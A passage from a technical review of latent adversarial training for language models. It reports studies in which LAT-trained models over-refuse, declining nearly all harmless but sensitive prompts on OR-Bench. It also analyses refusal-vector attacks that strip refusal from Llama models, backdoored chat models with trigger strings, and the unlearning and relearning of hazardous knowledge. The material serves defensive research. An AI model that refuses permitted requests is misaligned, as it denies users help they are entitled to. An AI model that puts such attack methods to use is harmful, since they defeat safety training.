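Abbas and colleagues applied the attack to each model using its own refusal vector, and also tried vectors from other models. The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused.

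| Model under attack | Its own vector | The original model's vector | The LAT model's vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama 2 7B | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Embedding perturbations | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

When each model was attacked with its own vector, the LAT model refused least often and the embedding version refused most often, by a wide margin. But when all three were attacked with the same vector, the LAT model refused most often. Both results can hold because the refusal rate depends on the quality of the vector as well as on the model.

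The original model's refusal rate was 20.4% when attacked with its own vector. The LAT model's rate was 25.8% when attacked with that same vector, but 16.9% when attacked with its own. LAT therefore made the model slightly harder to attack with a given vector, but it also made the model's own vector more effective for attacks, and the second effect was larger.

The embedding version's 38.1% refusal rate overstates its robustness. The same model refused only 13.7% of requests when the researchers used the vector from the LAT model, which suggests that much of the higher figure was due to a weak attack. An attacker could train a LAT version of the same model just to obtain its vector. If each model is judged by the most damaging vector tried on it, LAT has the highest refusal rate at 16.9%, compared with 13.7% for the embedding version and 10.8% for the original.

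These differences are small relative to the uncertainty. With the LAT vector, the LAT model and the original differ by 6.1 points, which is nearly three standard errors, but the LAT and embedding versions differ by only 3.3 points, or about one and a half standard errors. The paper describes LAT as notably worse than the original model when each is tested with its own vector, although the 95% confidence intervals for those two rates overlap. All three models still complied with most harmful requests under every vector, so none of this training offers much protection against someone who can edit the activations.

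To see why the LAT vector worked better, Abbas and colleagues computed the difference between the activations for each harmful instruction and its harmless partner. They then used singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the direction that accounts for the most variation in these differences, then the direction that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

| Model | Share of variance, first direction (%) | Share of variance, second direction (%) |
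| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama 2 7B | 49.4 | 4.8 |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8 | 4.8 |
| LAT | 54 | 20 |

The first two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the original. Abbas and colleagues had expected the perturbations to spread refusal over many directions, making it harder to remove with a single vector. They suggest that training under perturbations gives the model a more comprehensive representation of refusal, which a single vector can capture more precisely.

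The ranking of the models fits this explanation. The model with the highest share in its first direction (LAT) was the easiest to attack with its own vector, and the model with the lowest share (embedding perturbations) was the hardest. But there are only three models, and the experiment doesn't test the explanation directly. It also doesn't show what the second direction in the LAT model does. Removing both directions would show whether the second one helps the model to refuse.

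The researchers described refusal in the LAT model as more distributed in an earlier account of this work, but as more concentrated in the paper. Both descriptions have some basis in the data. The first direction holds 91% of the combined variance of the first two directions in the original model but only 73% in the LAT model, so refusal is spread more evenly between those two. Across all directions, however, the variance is more concentrated in the LAT model. "More concentrated" is the better description for understanding the attack, because the first direction alone also accounts for more of the variance than it does in the original model.

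LAT didn't move refusal to a different part of the network. When Abbas and colleagues repeated the attack with vectors from other layers, layer 14 remained the most effective in all three models. The LAT model gave many invalid answers when they used vectors from layers 2 to 4, which suggests that removing those directions damaged the model more generally. They had perturbed layer 4 during training but had no explanation for the effect at layers 2 and 3.

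### The age and size of the tested models

Sheshadri and colleagues published their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, but they tested jailbreaks on chat models from 2023 (Llama 2) and 2024 (Llama 3). All their experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Li and colleagues also tested LAT on Llama 3 8B, and Abbas and colleagues used only Llama 2 7B. Merzouk and colleagues later applied standard LAT to Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model of similar size.

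A larger model could be easier to jailbreak in some ways. A small model may fail to answer a request that is encoded or in a rare language because it doesn't understand the request, and a test would count this as robustness. A more capable model would understand more of these requests, so LAT would have to protect it against more kinds of prompt. But a more capable model may also be better at recognising harmful intent behind unfamiliar wording, which would make it easier to train.

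In Sheshadri and colleagues' training data, the refusal directly follows the prompt, but a reasoning model may produce thousands of tokens between the prompt and its answer. A developer training such a model would have to decide whether to put the refusal before or after the reasoning, and whether the adversary should also perturb the reasoning tokens. The success rates from these small chat models don't help much with either choice.

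## Removing backdoors and unwanted knowledge

Developers can collect known jailbreaks and train a model on them, but they can't collect a backdoor's trigger in the same way, because whoever planted it could have chosen almost anything. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) lists rare words, misspellings, sentence structures and writing styles among the triggers attackers have used. If the trigger is a nonsense word that never occurs in ordinary text, a model can be fine-tuned on any amount of clean data without the trigger ever appearing.

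Backdoors are the clearest case for LAT because a trigger, whatever it is, can affect the answer only by changing the activations that later layers use. An adversary that perturbs those activations could cause a similar change on a prompt without the trigger, and training would then teach the model to behave well in that state. The method works only if the adversary gets close to the state the trigger causes, but it may instead find other harmful states, including some that no prompt could produce.

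### Planted trojans in three kinds of model

Casper and colleagues tested this idea on trojans they had planted themselves. In each experiment, they fine-tuned a model on poisoned data, then on clean data with one of three kinds of perturbation: adversarial changes to the input or embeddings, untargeted adversarial changes to a hidden layer (LAT), or random noise added to a hidden layer. They tried several limits on the size of the perturbation and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on clean data and robustness.

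The image classifier was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with eight trojans that each caused a particular wrong label. Four were triggered by a square patch and four by a natural feature that already appeared in some images. For the patch trojans, LAT improved the area under the trade-off curve by 68% more than input-space training did, the same figure as for unfamiliar kinds of attack. For the natural-feature trojans, its advantage was only 1.5%. This may be because the clean training images contained some of those features with correct labels, so any method could unlearn these trojans from the data.

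The 68% figures are weaker evidence for LAT than they seem. They compare two improvements, so they don't show how large either one was. Input-space training was a weak baseline, since most of its checkpoints were less robust to the unfamiliar attacks than the model was before that training. Casper and colleagues also tried LAT at different layers and chose one with good clean and robust performance, which gave LAT an extra setting to tune.

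The text classification experiment used DeBERTa-v3-large, a relative of BERT, to detect descriptions of people being injured. LAT outperformed embedding perturbations by 1.1% on adversarial examples written by people and by 1.0% on the trojans. Each of the eight trojans was a mislabelled sentence that appeared 250 times in the training data. One described a robot doctor healing a patient and was labelled as an injury. Memorising eight sentences is a much narrower problem than learning a trigger that works in any prompt.

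The text-generation experiment came closer to a real backdoor. Llama 2 7B learned to output a fixed nonsense sentence after each of eight keywords, such as "alpha" and "bravo". Casper and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 10,000 clean examples and measured its loss on the nonsense sentences, where a higher loss means more forgetting. LAT removed the trojans better than embedding perturbations when the clean data came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Embedding perturbations removed the same trojans better when the data came from BeaverTails, another collection of harmless and harmful answers, so changing the clean data alone was enough to reverse the result.

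In the same experiment, some trojans grew stronger under all three kinds of perturbation. The perturbations may not have been the cause, because the experiment didn't include a run of clean fine-tuning without them.

These mixed results may be partly due to the untargeted adversary. It perturbs the model to make it worse at predicting ordinary text, and few such perturbations would produce a state like the one just before the model recites a particular nonsense sentence.

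### Five backdoored chat models

Sheshadri and colleagues had the adversary try to elicit a specific unwanted behavior. They assumed that the developer knows roughly what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. They tested this on five chat models from a backdoor-finding competition run by Rando and colleagues. Each model gave harmful answers only when the prompt contained its trigger.

The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the model. With a perturbation δ, a harmless answer c and a harmful answer r, the loss is

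$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{P_\theta(c \mid x, \delta)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(r \mid x, \delta)}{P_{\theta^*}(r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, θ\* stands for the frozen weights and β scales the comparison. The adversary minimises the same loss with c and r swapped. At the start of training and without a perturbation, both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the adversary makes the harmful answer 20,000 times more likely relative to the harmless one, the defence loss rises to about 1.3. The difference between the two logarithms is the quantity h from CAPO. CAPO trains h towards a fixed value, whereas DPO keeps increasing it, with a gradient that shrinks as h grows.

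Sheshadri and colleagues applied the adversary to the "harmless" half of HH-RLHF, at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, and used the "helpful" half as benign data. They measured the result with a reward model from the same competition, which scores safe answers higher than unsafe ones. The table shows average rewards for four of the five models.

| Trigger | Trigger present, before training | Trigger present, DPO | Trigger present, DPO with LAT | Trigger absent, DPO with LAT |
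| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone left all of these backdoors working to some degree, and it strengthened the one in the fifth model, whose trigger was CalatheaOrnata. LAT raised the reward by several points in each case. These results are much stronger evidence for LAT than those from Casper and colleagues, because the improvements are large and someone else had planted the backdoors.

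LAT still didn't remove the backdoors completely. The trigger "SpyL4bb" lowered the reward by 8.4 points before training and by 1.1 after DPO with LAT. "ILoveAppleJuice" lowered it by 8.0 points before and 3.9 after, so about half of its effect remained.

Sheshadri and colleagues also trained on prompts containing guesses at the triggers made by a team in the competition. This raised the triggered rewards further, for example from 0.00 to 0.69 for ILoveAppleJuice and from 2.78 to 3.38 for SpyL4bb. On CalatheaOrnata, the reward was −12.74 after DPO with these guesses and 2.43 when LAT was added. Such guesses therefore seem worth including when a developer has them, but they did not replace the latent adversary.

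LAT mostly reduced general ability only slightly. According to the caption of the paper's MMLU table, the loss was less than one percentage point compared with DPO. This is true or nearly true of nine of the ten comparisons, where losses were between 0.5 and 1.0 points. In the tenth, for GlobalWarmingIsReal! with guessed triggers, accuracy was 44.1% with LAT and 46.4% without it. Each figure comes from a single model, so the outlier could be an unlucky run, or it could be a misprint. Someone planning a training run should still allow for a loss of two points or more.

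The paper's suggestion that LAT is a solution to the "sleeper agent" problem goes beyond this evidence. All five triggers were fixed strings, whereas Hubinger and colleagues' model reacted to signs that the year was 2024. The backdoors also produced the kind of harmful answers that a public dataset already covers. A developer who didn't know what a backdoor did would have no such answers to target and would have to use an untargeted adversary.

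Other methods make different assumptions about what the defender knows. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the trigger and can insert it into any prompt. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping this also disables the unknown one. This approach depends on the two backdoors sharing internal mechanisms, much as LAT depends on different failures sharing internal states. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies such overlap by planting eight backdoors, removing one at a time and measuring the effect on the others.

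### Forgetting Harry Potter and hazardous subjects

In unlearning, the developer has the text the model should forget but can't list every prompt that might bring it back. The adversary therefore looks for perturbations that make the text likely again, and training teaches the model to suppress the text even when those perturbations are applied.

To remove knowledge of Harry Potter, Sheshadri and colleagues started from "Who's Harry Potter" (WHP), Eldan and Russinovich's method of fine-tuning a model on a version of the books with generic names and details. They made a "contrastive" version of WHP by adding an away term that lowers the probability of the original text, and then added LAT. The table shows MMLU accuracy and a familiarity score, which is lower when the model shows less knowledge of the books. The familiarity tests used Spanish translations, jailbreak prompts, and prompts containing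 summaries or excerpts of the books.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | MMLU (%) | Spanish | Jailbreak | Summary | Excerpt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.7 | 0.683 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.705 |
| WHP | 46.3 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| Contrastive WHP | 45.6 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Contrastive WHP with LAT | 43.9 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |

Adding LAT to WHP gave the lowest familiarity in every test, but plain WHP removed most of the familiarity on its own. With summaries in the prompt, for instance, plain WHP lowered the score from 0.575 to 0.071, and the LAT version lowered it to 0.039. The LAT model also lost 2.8 points on MMLU, compared with 0.4 for plain WHP, so plain WHP would be the better choice for many purposes.

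The benefit also depended on the set-up. When Sheshadri and colleagues used low-rank adapters and rescaled perturbations, LAT barely improved on contrastive WHP. Familiarity fell from 0.052 to 0.050 under jailbreak prompts and from 0.130 to 0.119 with summaries.

The second unlearning experiment used WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous biology and cybersecurity, on which guessing scores 25%. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B with two methods. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the forbidden documents directly. RMU, which moves the activations for those documents toward a fixed random vector, has the following loss once the adversary joins in:

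$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t \in x_{\text{forget}}} \|M_\theta(t, \delta) - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t \in x_{\text{retain}}} \|M_\theta(t) - M_{\theta^*}(t)\|^2$$

M is the activation for token t at the layer where RMU acts, L is the number of tokens and u is a random vector of length 1. The constant c, set to 6.5, is the length of the target vector. The second sum, weighted by α = 1,200, keeps activations for ordinary text close to those of the original model. The perturbation appears only in the first sum, so training pushes the activations toward the random target even when the adversary's perturbation is chosen to restore the forbidden text.

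LAT made unlearning more effective. With gradient ascent, biology accuracy fell from 62.5% to 37.4% without LAT and to 26.9% with it, which is close to the score expected from guessing. With RMU, cybersecurity accuracy fell from 43.2% to 28.4% without LAT and to 24.4% with it.

The effect of LAT on general ability depended on the unlearning method it was combined with. Adding LAT to RMU lowered accuracy by another 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 points on AGIEval, a second general benchmark. With gradient ascent, AGIEval accuracy was slightly higher with LAT (32.1%) than without it (30.2%). The original model scored 39.5%, so gradient ascent alone lowered accuracy by 9.3 points, far more than adding LAT to RMU did.

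### Relearning

A model that scores no better than guessing may have lost the knowledge or only stopped using it. One way to find out is to fine-tune it briefly and see how quickly the knowledge comes back. Sheshadri and colleagues trained on the same two examples from the forbidden documents up to 20 times and recorded the highest WMDP accuracy along the way.

On average, this recovered 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models without LAT, and 59.9% with it. They conclude that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning. Their accuracy figures for two of the comparisons give a less favourable picture:

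| Method and subject | Accuracy after unlearning (%) | Accuracy after relearning (%) | Points regained | Share of gap regained (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent, biology | 37.4 | 63.0 | 25.6 | 102 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 26.9 | 55.4 | 28.5 | 80 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 28.4 | 35.0 | 6.6 | 45 |
| RMU with LAT, cybersecurity | 24.4 | 31.0 | 6.6 | 35 |

The LAT models regained at least as many points as the others. They regained a smaller share of what they had lost only because they had started further below the original model. The biology comparison is a little unfair to LAT, since the model without it had already recovered everything and had little left to gain. The cybersecurity comparison doesn't have that problem, and there the LAT model scored 4 points lower than the other model both before and after relearning. An attacker would still get a less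 knowledgeable model, but mainly because unlearning with LAT had removed more knowledge to begin with. There is no sign that the LAT model relearned more slowly.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) later found no advantage when comparing eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology on Llama 3 8B. Che, Casper and colleagues attacked the models with prompts and by tampering, which here means perturbing activations, pruning weights or fine-tuning. Their unlearning score is 1 for a model that can only guess on WMDP but keeps all its general ability, and 0 for the original model.

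| Measure | Original Llama 3 8B | RMU | RMU with LAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP biology (%) | 70 | 26 | 32 |
| After the best prompt attack (%) | 75 | 34 | 39 |
| After the best tampering attack (%) | 71 | 57 | 64 |
| MMLU (%) | 64 | 59 | 60 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.8 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| AGIEval (%) | 41 | 42 | 39 |
| Unlearning score | 0 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

RMU with LAT unlearned less than RMU alone and also did worse under both kinds of attack. Tampering raised the score of the RMU model by 31 points and that of the RMU model with LAT by 32, so LAT again made little difference to how much knowledge an attacker could recover.

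Che and colleagues include several people who worked on the LAT papers, so this isn't a fully independent test, though they had no obvious motive to make LAT look bad. The result may partly reflect tuning, because they list the same layers, learning rate and batch size for both versions of RMU. The LAT version might have needed more training, since the adversary makes the forget loss harder to lower. The LAT version's slightly higher MMLU and MT-Bench scores fit that explanation. One training run per method isn't enough to show that LAT generally harms RMU, but the result does suggest that the gains on Zephyr may not carry over to another model.

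### Removal or suppression?

Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesised that LAT removes the parts of the network that produce unwanted behaviour. They say their results support this hypothesis but do not yet confirm it. Most later evidence suggests that unlearning suppresses knowledge rather than removing it.

Che and colleagues found that a single gradient step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One step on harmless text is unlikely to have taught a model that much about dangerous biology. The knowledge was probably still in the weights, and the step made it accessible again.

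O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide a better control in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about dual-use biology filtered out. They then applied circuit breaking to the model trained on ordinary data, with and without LAT. Circuit breaking, called RR in the tests with human jailbreakers, pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original directions. The two versions performed about equally well overall, although the LAT version resisted some prompt attacks better.

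They then fine-tuned all the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Hazardous knowledge quickly returned in the circuit-broken models, with or without LAT, but the filtered models gained none. If WikiText had taught the missing facts, the filtered models would have learned them too. So the circuit-broken models almost certainly had the knowledge all along, and adding LAT hadn't removed it.

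The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology itself, far longer than the circuit-broken models did. But they could use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it, which circuit breaking prevented, so suppression can be useful even when a model never learned the information. None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that supplied the information.

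A model that never learned the material is also the right standard for judging removal. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for a design that can switch off what it learned from a particular source. With the Harry Potter component off, the model relearned the books at nearly the same rate as one that had never seen them. The published LAT experiments on Harry Potter models don't include this comparison.

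LAT may do little against relearning because its adversary changes activations, while fine-tuning changes the weights. Changing the weights can shift the activations at every layer and token, and no bound limits the total change. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes methods that search for the worst small change to the weights instead. In Che and colleagues' tests, the most resistant method was TAR, which trains against a simulated fine-tuning attack. Its WMDP accuracy reached only 36% after the best tampering attack, but its MT-Bench score was 1.2 out of 10, so the model had little general usefulness left.

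It is less clear whether backdoors return after further training, because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test this for the ones they removed. One test would be to fine-tune a treated model on a few prompts with the old trigger, then teach the same behaviour with a new trigger to a model that never had a backdoor. If the treated model learned the behaviour much faster, its backdoor had only been dormant. Until someone runs that test, developers should repeat the backdoor checks after any further fine-tuning of a treated model.

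## Measuring the loss on benign tasks

A model that refused every request would pass every jailbreak test, so an attack success rate means little without a measure of how useful the model still is. In published measurements, models trained with LAT range from losing almost no usefulness to accepting only 13% of harmless requests. The results conflict most for one base model, Llama 2 7B.

### The same two Llama models, tested twice

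Alongside their jailbreak tests, Sheshadri and colleagues measured utility with MMLU, a one-turn version of MT-Bench, and the share of harmless requests that the model answered. GPT-4 wrote those requests in the style of the harmful training prompts, and a program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase.

Le and colleagues re-tested LAT in May 2026 as a baseline for LPA, their method of training on personality statements. They used MMLU, the normal two-turn MT-Bench and GSM8K. They also report a "clean" score, which appears to be the share of harmless requests that the model accepts. The table shows each score before and after LAT.

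| Measure | Llama 3 8B, original tests | Llama 3 8B, re-test | Llama 2 7B, original tests | Llama 2 7B, re-test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (%) | 63.8 → 61.3 | 63.0 → 61.3 | 46.4 → above 44.8 | 46.4 → 43.8 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.39 → 8.29 | 7.94 → 7.63 | 6.33 → 5.86 | 6.32 → 1.89 |
| Harmless requests accepted (%) | 100 → 99.8 | 99 → 92 | 97.6 → 96.2 | 78 → 13 |
| GSM8K (%) | Not tested | 75.4 → 45.8 | Not tested | 24.4 → 7.7 |

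On Llama 3, the two papers roughly agree where their tests overlap. Both report an MMLU accuracy of 61.3% after LAT. In the original tests, the MMLU loss of 2.5 points was nearly three times its standard error across three training runs, so it is probably real. The MT-Bench loss of 0.10 was smaller than its standard error of 0.13. In the re-test, the MT-Bench loss was somewhat larger, and the share of harmless requests accepted fell by 7 points, a loss that users would notice but that is not severe.

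The worrying result for Llama 3 is GSM8K, where the score fell from 75.4% to 45.8%. Sheshadri and colleagues couldn't have seen this because they didn't test multi-step reasoning. MMLU is a poor substitute because test programs usually grade it by comparing the probabilities of four answer letters, so the model doesn't have to write anything. On GSM8K, the model has to write out several steps, and one wrong step usually ruins the answer. If every problem took five steps and mistakes were independent, a fall in accuracy per step from 94.5% to 85.5% would be enough to cause the whole drop.

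The score alone doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have made more arithmetic mistakes, refused some of the questions, or put the final number where the grader didn't look for it. The away term could also have contributed. Many of the harmful answers in the training data are presumably step-by-step instructions, and lowering their probability might make step-by-step explanations less likely in general. Someone with access to the model could narrow down the cause by reading 50 of its wrong answers.

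A large GSM8K loss on Llama 3 doesn't seem inevitable. Merzouk and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with the earlier re-test, report that Llama 3 performed comparably with LAT and LPA on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA (a test of whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions). In the re-test, LPA was 28 points ahead on GSM8K. Merzouk and colleagues write that they stopped LAT training when utility began to fall, which would explain the difference if they also did this in the Llama 3 run.

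The two papers' results for Llama 2 conflict. The original model scored 6.3 on MT-Bench in both, but the LAT model scored 5.86 in one and 1.89 in the other. The lowest score is 1, so 1.89 is about what one would expect from a model that refuses or fails to answer nearly every question. But that model's MMLU accuracy fell by only 2.6 points.

The refusals of harmless requests may also help explain the near-perfect robustness that Le and colleagues measured on the same Llama 2 model, where no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time. A model that refuses 87% of harmless requests would probably refuse almost all harmful ones too.

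Le and colleagues re-tested CAT, the embedding-space method, in the same way. On Llama 2, it did far less damage than LAT: the model accepted 67% of harmless requests and scored 5.55 on MT-Bench and 22.4% on GSM8K. But CAT left the model easier to jailbreak with PAIR than before training. On Llama 3, the ranking of the two methods by utility depended on the benchmark. CAT lost less than LAT on GSM8K (scoring 67.7%) but more on MT-Bench (6.86), and models trained with either method accepted 92% of harmless requests.

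### Why the Llama 2 results might differ

The number of turns in MT-Bench can't explain the gap. Le and colleagues report a score for each turn, and their Llama 2 LAT model scored 2.38 on the first, far below the 5.86 in the original one-turn test. Longer conversations don't appear to be a particular weakness of LAT, since on Llama 3 it lowered the first-turn score by 0.52 and the second-turn score by only 0.13.

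The system prompt is a more plausible reason. Le and colleagues list a long safety prompt as the one "used in the LAT baseline", but don't make clear whether it was used in training, testing or both. It tells the model to be helpful but to avoid anything harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal. Such a prompt could easily make an already reluctant model refuse. The original Llama 2 accepted only 78% of harmless requests in the re-test, compared with 97.6% in the first paper, so either the prompt or the requests in the re-test made even the original model refuse more often. However, its MT-Bench score was practically the same in both papers. If the safety prompt was used in the MT-Bench re-test, it must have affected the LAT model much more than the original.

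The most likely explanation is that the papers tested different trained models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose ε with a sweep and averaged three runs. Le and colleagues don't say whether they trained their own LAT model or downloaded a published one. They give a training time for LAT, which suggests that they trained it, but the identical MMLU score on Llama 3 suggests that they may have used a published model. Too large an ε or too many training steps would produce the pattern they found on Llama 2, where nearly every attack failed and the model refused most harmless requests. They report one score for LAT on each test and no spread between runs, so a single bad run could explain the whole result. Running the published Llama 2 weights through both sets of tests, with and without the safety prompt, would help check this explanation.

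If Le and colleagues trained their own model, the benign loss might also have differed. They give the size of LAT's benign dataset but don't specify whether training used SFT or the KL penalty.

Le and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome because they propose a rival method, LPA. They selected LPA's settings with a limit on the MMLU loss and screened out models whose answers often got stuck in loops, but they describe no such selection for LAT. This would favour LPA, even if unintentionally. Their summary also understates LPA's losses. It gives the worst loss of utility as 0.9%, but their results show LPA lowering Llama 3's MT-Bench score from 7.94 to 7.34, a 7.6% loss that puts it below LAT's score.

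Sheshadri and colleagues had an interest too, since they were proposing LAT and chose which tests to run. Their three measures included none of the tests on which later researchers found the largest losses. This omission is not a reason to distrust their numbers, which the re-test largely confirmed on Llama 3. But they described the result as "minimal side effects", which is a stronger claim than MMLU, single-turn conversation and easy compliance tests can support.

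### Harmless requests that look harmful

In published tests, LAT has done worst on over-refusal. Merzouk and colleagues measured it on Qwen3-8B with OR-Bench-Hard-1K, the most difficult part of OR-Bench. This subset has 1,000 harmless prompts in ten sensitive categories, such as privacy, self-harm and violence. Its creators selected them because widely used models often refuse them. A language model sorted the responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which decline the question but offer something else. Both kinds of refusal count towards the over-refusal rate.

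The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of the 1,000 prompts. LPA raised this to 66% and LAT to 99%, at checkpoints where harmful requests succeeded at similarly low rates under both methods. The sampling error is only about 3 points. The judge surely made some mistakes, but it would have to be extremely unreliable to create a difference of this size.

The prompts include the kinds of questions people ask about medicine, chemistry, computer security and fiction, so refusing 99% of them would be a serious problem in a general assistant. A refusal rate of 0% isn't a realistic target, because the benchmark consists of prompts that other models refused, and some of them may be borderline. The increase over the original model is a better measure, and LAT raised the rate by 46 percentage points out of a possible 47.

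Merzouk and colleagues tried to avoid this sort of damage by stopping LAT early, which kept scores on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA close to the original model's. The model still refused nearly every sensitive question. None of those three benchmarks contains requests that a cautious model would refuse, so a developer who uses only them to decide when to stop training will not notice over-refusal until users complain.

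Le and colleagues report much less contrast between the methods, with over-refusal rates of 99.6% for LAT and 97.3% for LPA on the same benchmark, apparently using Llama 3. LPA therefore answers 27 prompts in 1,000 and LAT answers 4, a difference of little practical value, though they describe LPA as better calibrated. They give no rate for the original model, so readers can't tell how much of the refusal either kind of training caused.

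The LPA result shows that an ordinary compliance test can be misleading. The LPA version of Llama 3 accepted 99% of plain harmless requests, just as the original model did, but refused nearly everything in OR-Bench-Hard. The compliance test in the original LAT paper may have had the same weakness. GPT-4 wrote the test's requests in the style of the harmful prompts, but a request can match that style, for example by being a short command, without containing any alarming words. The program detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so it would also have missed indirect ones.

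These over-refusal figures cover two models and come from researchers who were promoting an alternative to LAT. The Qwen3-8B run also used fine-tuning on benign answers to preserve usefulness, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues found that a KL penalty usually worked better for more capable models. A well-tuned LAT run might therefore do better than 99%, though nobody has yet published one that does so on this benchmark.

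### Robustness and utility on four more models

Assogba and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. They trained four models with the same LAT recipe, then tested them on 404 harmful requests, each rewritten with twelve jailbreaks. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers, as rated by two StrongREJECT graders. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

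| Model | Safety | Combined utility | MMLU | IFEval | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 84.7 → 83.1 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 74.2 → 65.5 | 56.8 → 56.7 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100 → 95.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 84.4 → 60.8 | 72.3 → 70.5 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100 → 86.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.2 → 35.9 | 68.2 → 58.7 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 |

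The safer a model was after training, the more utility it had lost. Qwen lost very little utility but was still fairly easy to jailbreak, while Llama 3.1 became almost impossible to jailbreak and nearly useless. This suggests that the same training procedure left the models at different points on a trade-off between safety and utility, and that Llama 3.1 might have kept much more of its utility if training had stopped earlier. The evidence is limited to one run on each of four models, and the researchers didn't publish intermediate checkpoints that could be used to test this explanation.

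MMLU again showed little of the loss. Gemma 2 9B lost 1.8 points on MMLU and 55.4 on IFEval, while Gemma 2 2B lost 0.1 points on MMLU and 21.1 on IFEval.

IFEval may be especially sensitive to jailbreak defences because many jailbreaks depend on instruction-following. The twelve jailbreaks in this study included prompts that asked the model to play an amoral character, complete a dataset in JSON format or reassemble a request from fragments. A model that can no longer follow complicated instructions would fail at those tasks and look safer without being any better at recognising harm. Assogba and colleagues varied the defences and found that IFEval scores fell roughly linearly as safety scores rose.

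Assogba and colleagues measured fluency on answers to the harmful requests. A polite refusal is fluent, so Llama 3.1's score of 31.6 means that it often responded with badly written or unintelligible text. The graders count such text as safe, so some of the 99.8 safety score comes from damage to the model. Answering harmful requests also isn't a benign task, so fluency on them arguably doesn't belong in a utility score. Averaging only MMLU and IFEval gives a loss of 38 points on Llama 3.1 instead of 48, which is still severe.

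Assogba and colleagues were also comparing LAT with a defence of their own, which adjusts selected internal features while the model runs. Their results don't always favour their own method. On Qwen2.5 7B, LAT had higher safety and utility than their method at a setting that allowed a drop of up to 10 points on any one utility measure (70.4 for safety and 79.5 for utility). A more serious concern is that their printed objective omits the benign loss, so the largest drops in the table might come from LAT without the part meant to protect ordinary behaviour.

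### How resisting perturbations can cause over-refusal

The two-number example from the training loop shows why a model might start refusing harmless prompts. In that example, a harmful prompt at (1.0, 0.5) had a refusal probability of 0.82 with the refusal read-out w = (2, −1), and the worst perturbation with ε = 0.5 lowered it to 0.59.

The simplest repair is to add a constant b to the logit. The adversary can lower the logit by at most ε times the length of w, so the constant that exactly cancels the attack is

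$$b = \epsilon\,\|w\| = 0.5 \times 2.24 = 1.12$$

The refusal probability under attack then returns to 0.82, but the constant applies to every prompt. For a harmless prompt that resembles the harmful one, with the activation (0.2, 0.6), it raises the logit from −0.2 to 0.92 and the refusal probability from 0.45 to 0.71. An everyday prompt at (−1.5, 1.0) starts with a logit of −4, so its refusal probability only rises from 0.02 to 0.05.

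Both prompts' logits rise by the same amount, but the sigmoid is steepest near a probability of 0.5, so the prompt that started closer to 0.5 changes more in probability. This matches the measurements, in which LAT models accept most plain requests and refuse nearly all sensitive ones.

A better repair exists in this example. The adversary can move the harmful activation to any point within 0.5 of where it started. If the harmless activation were one of those points, the adversary could reproduce it exactly, and the later layers would receive the same two numbers in both cases. They couldn't refuse one and answer the other, so robustness and usefulness would be in unavoidable conflict. But the distance between the two activations is

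$$\sqrt{(1.0-0.2)^2 + (0.5-0.6)^2} = 0.81$$

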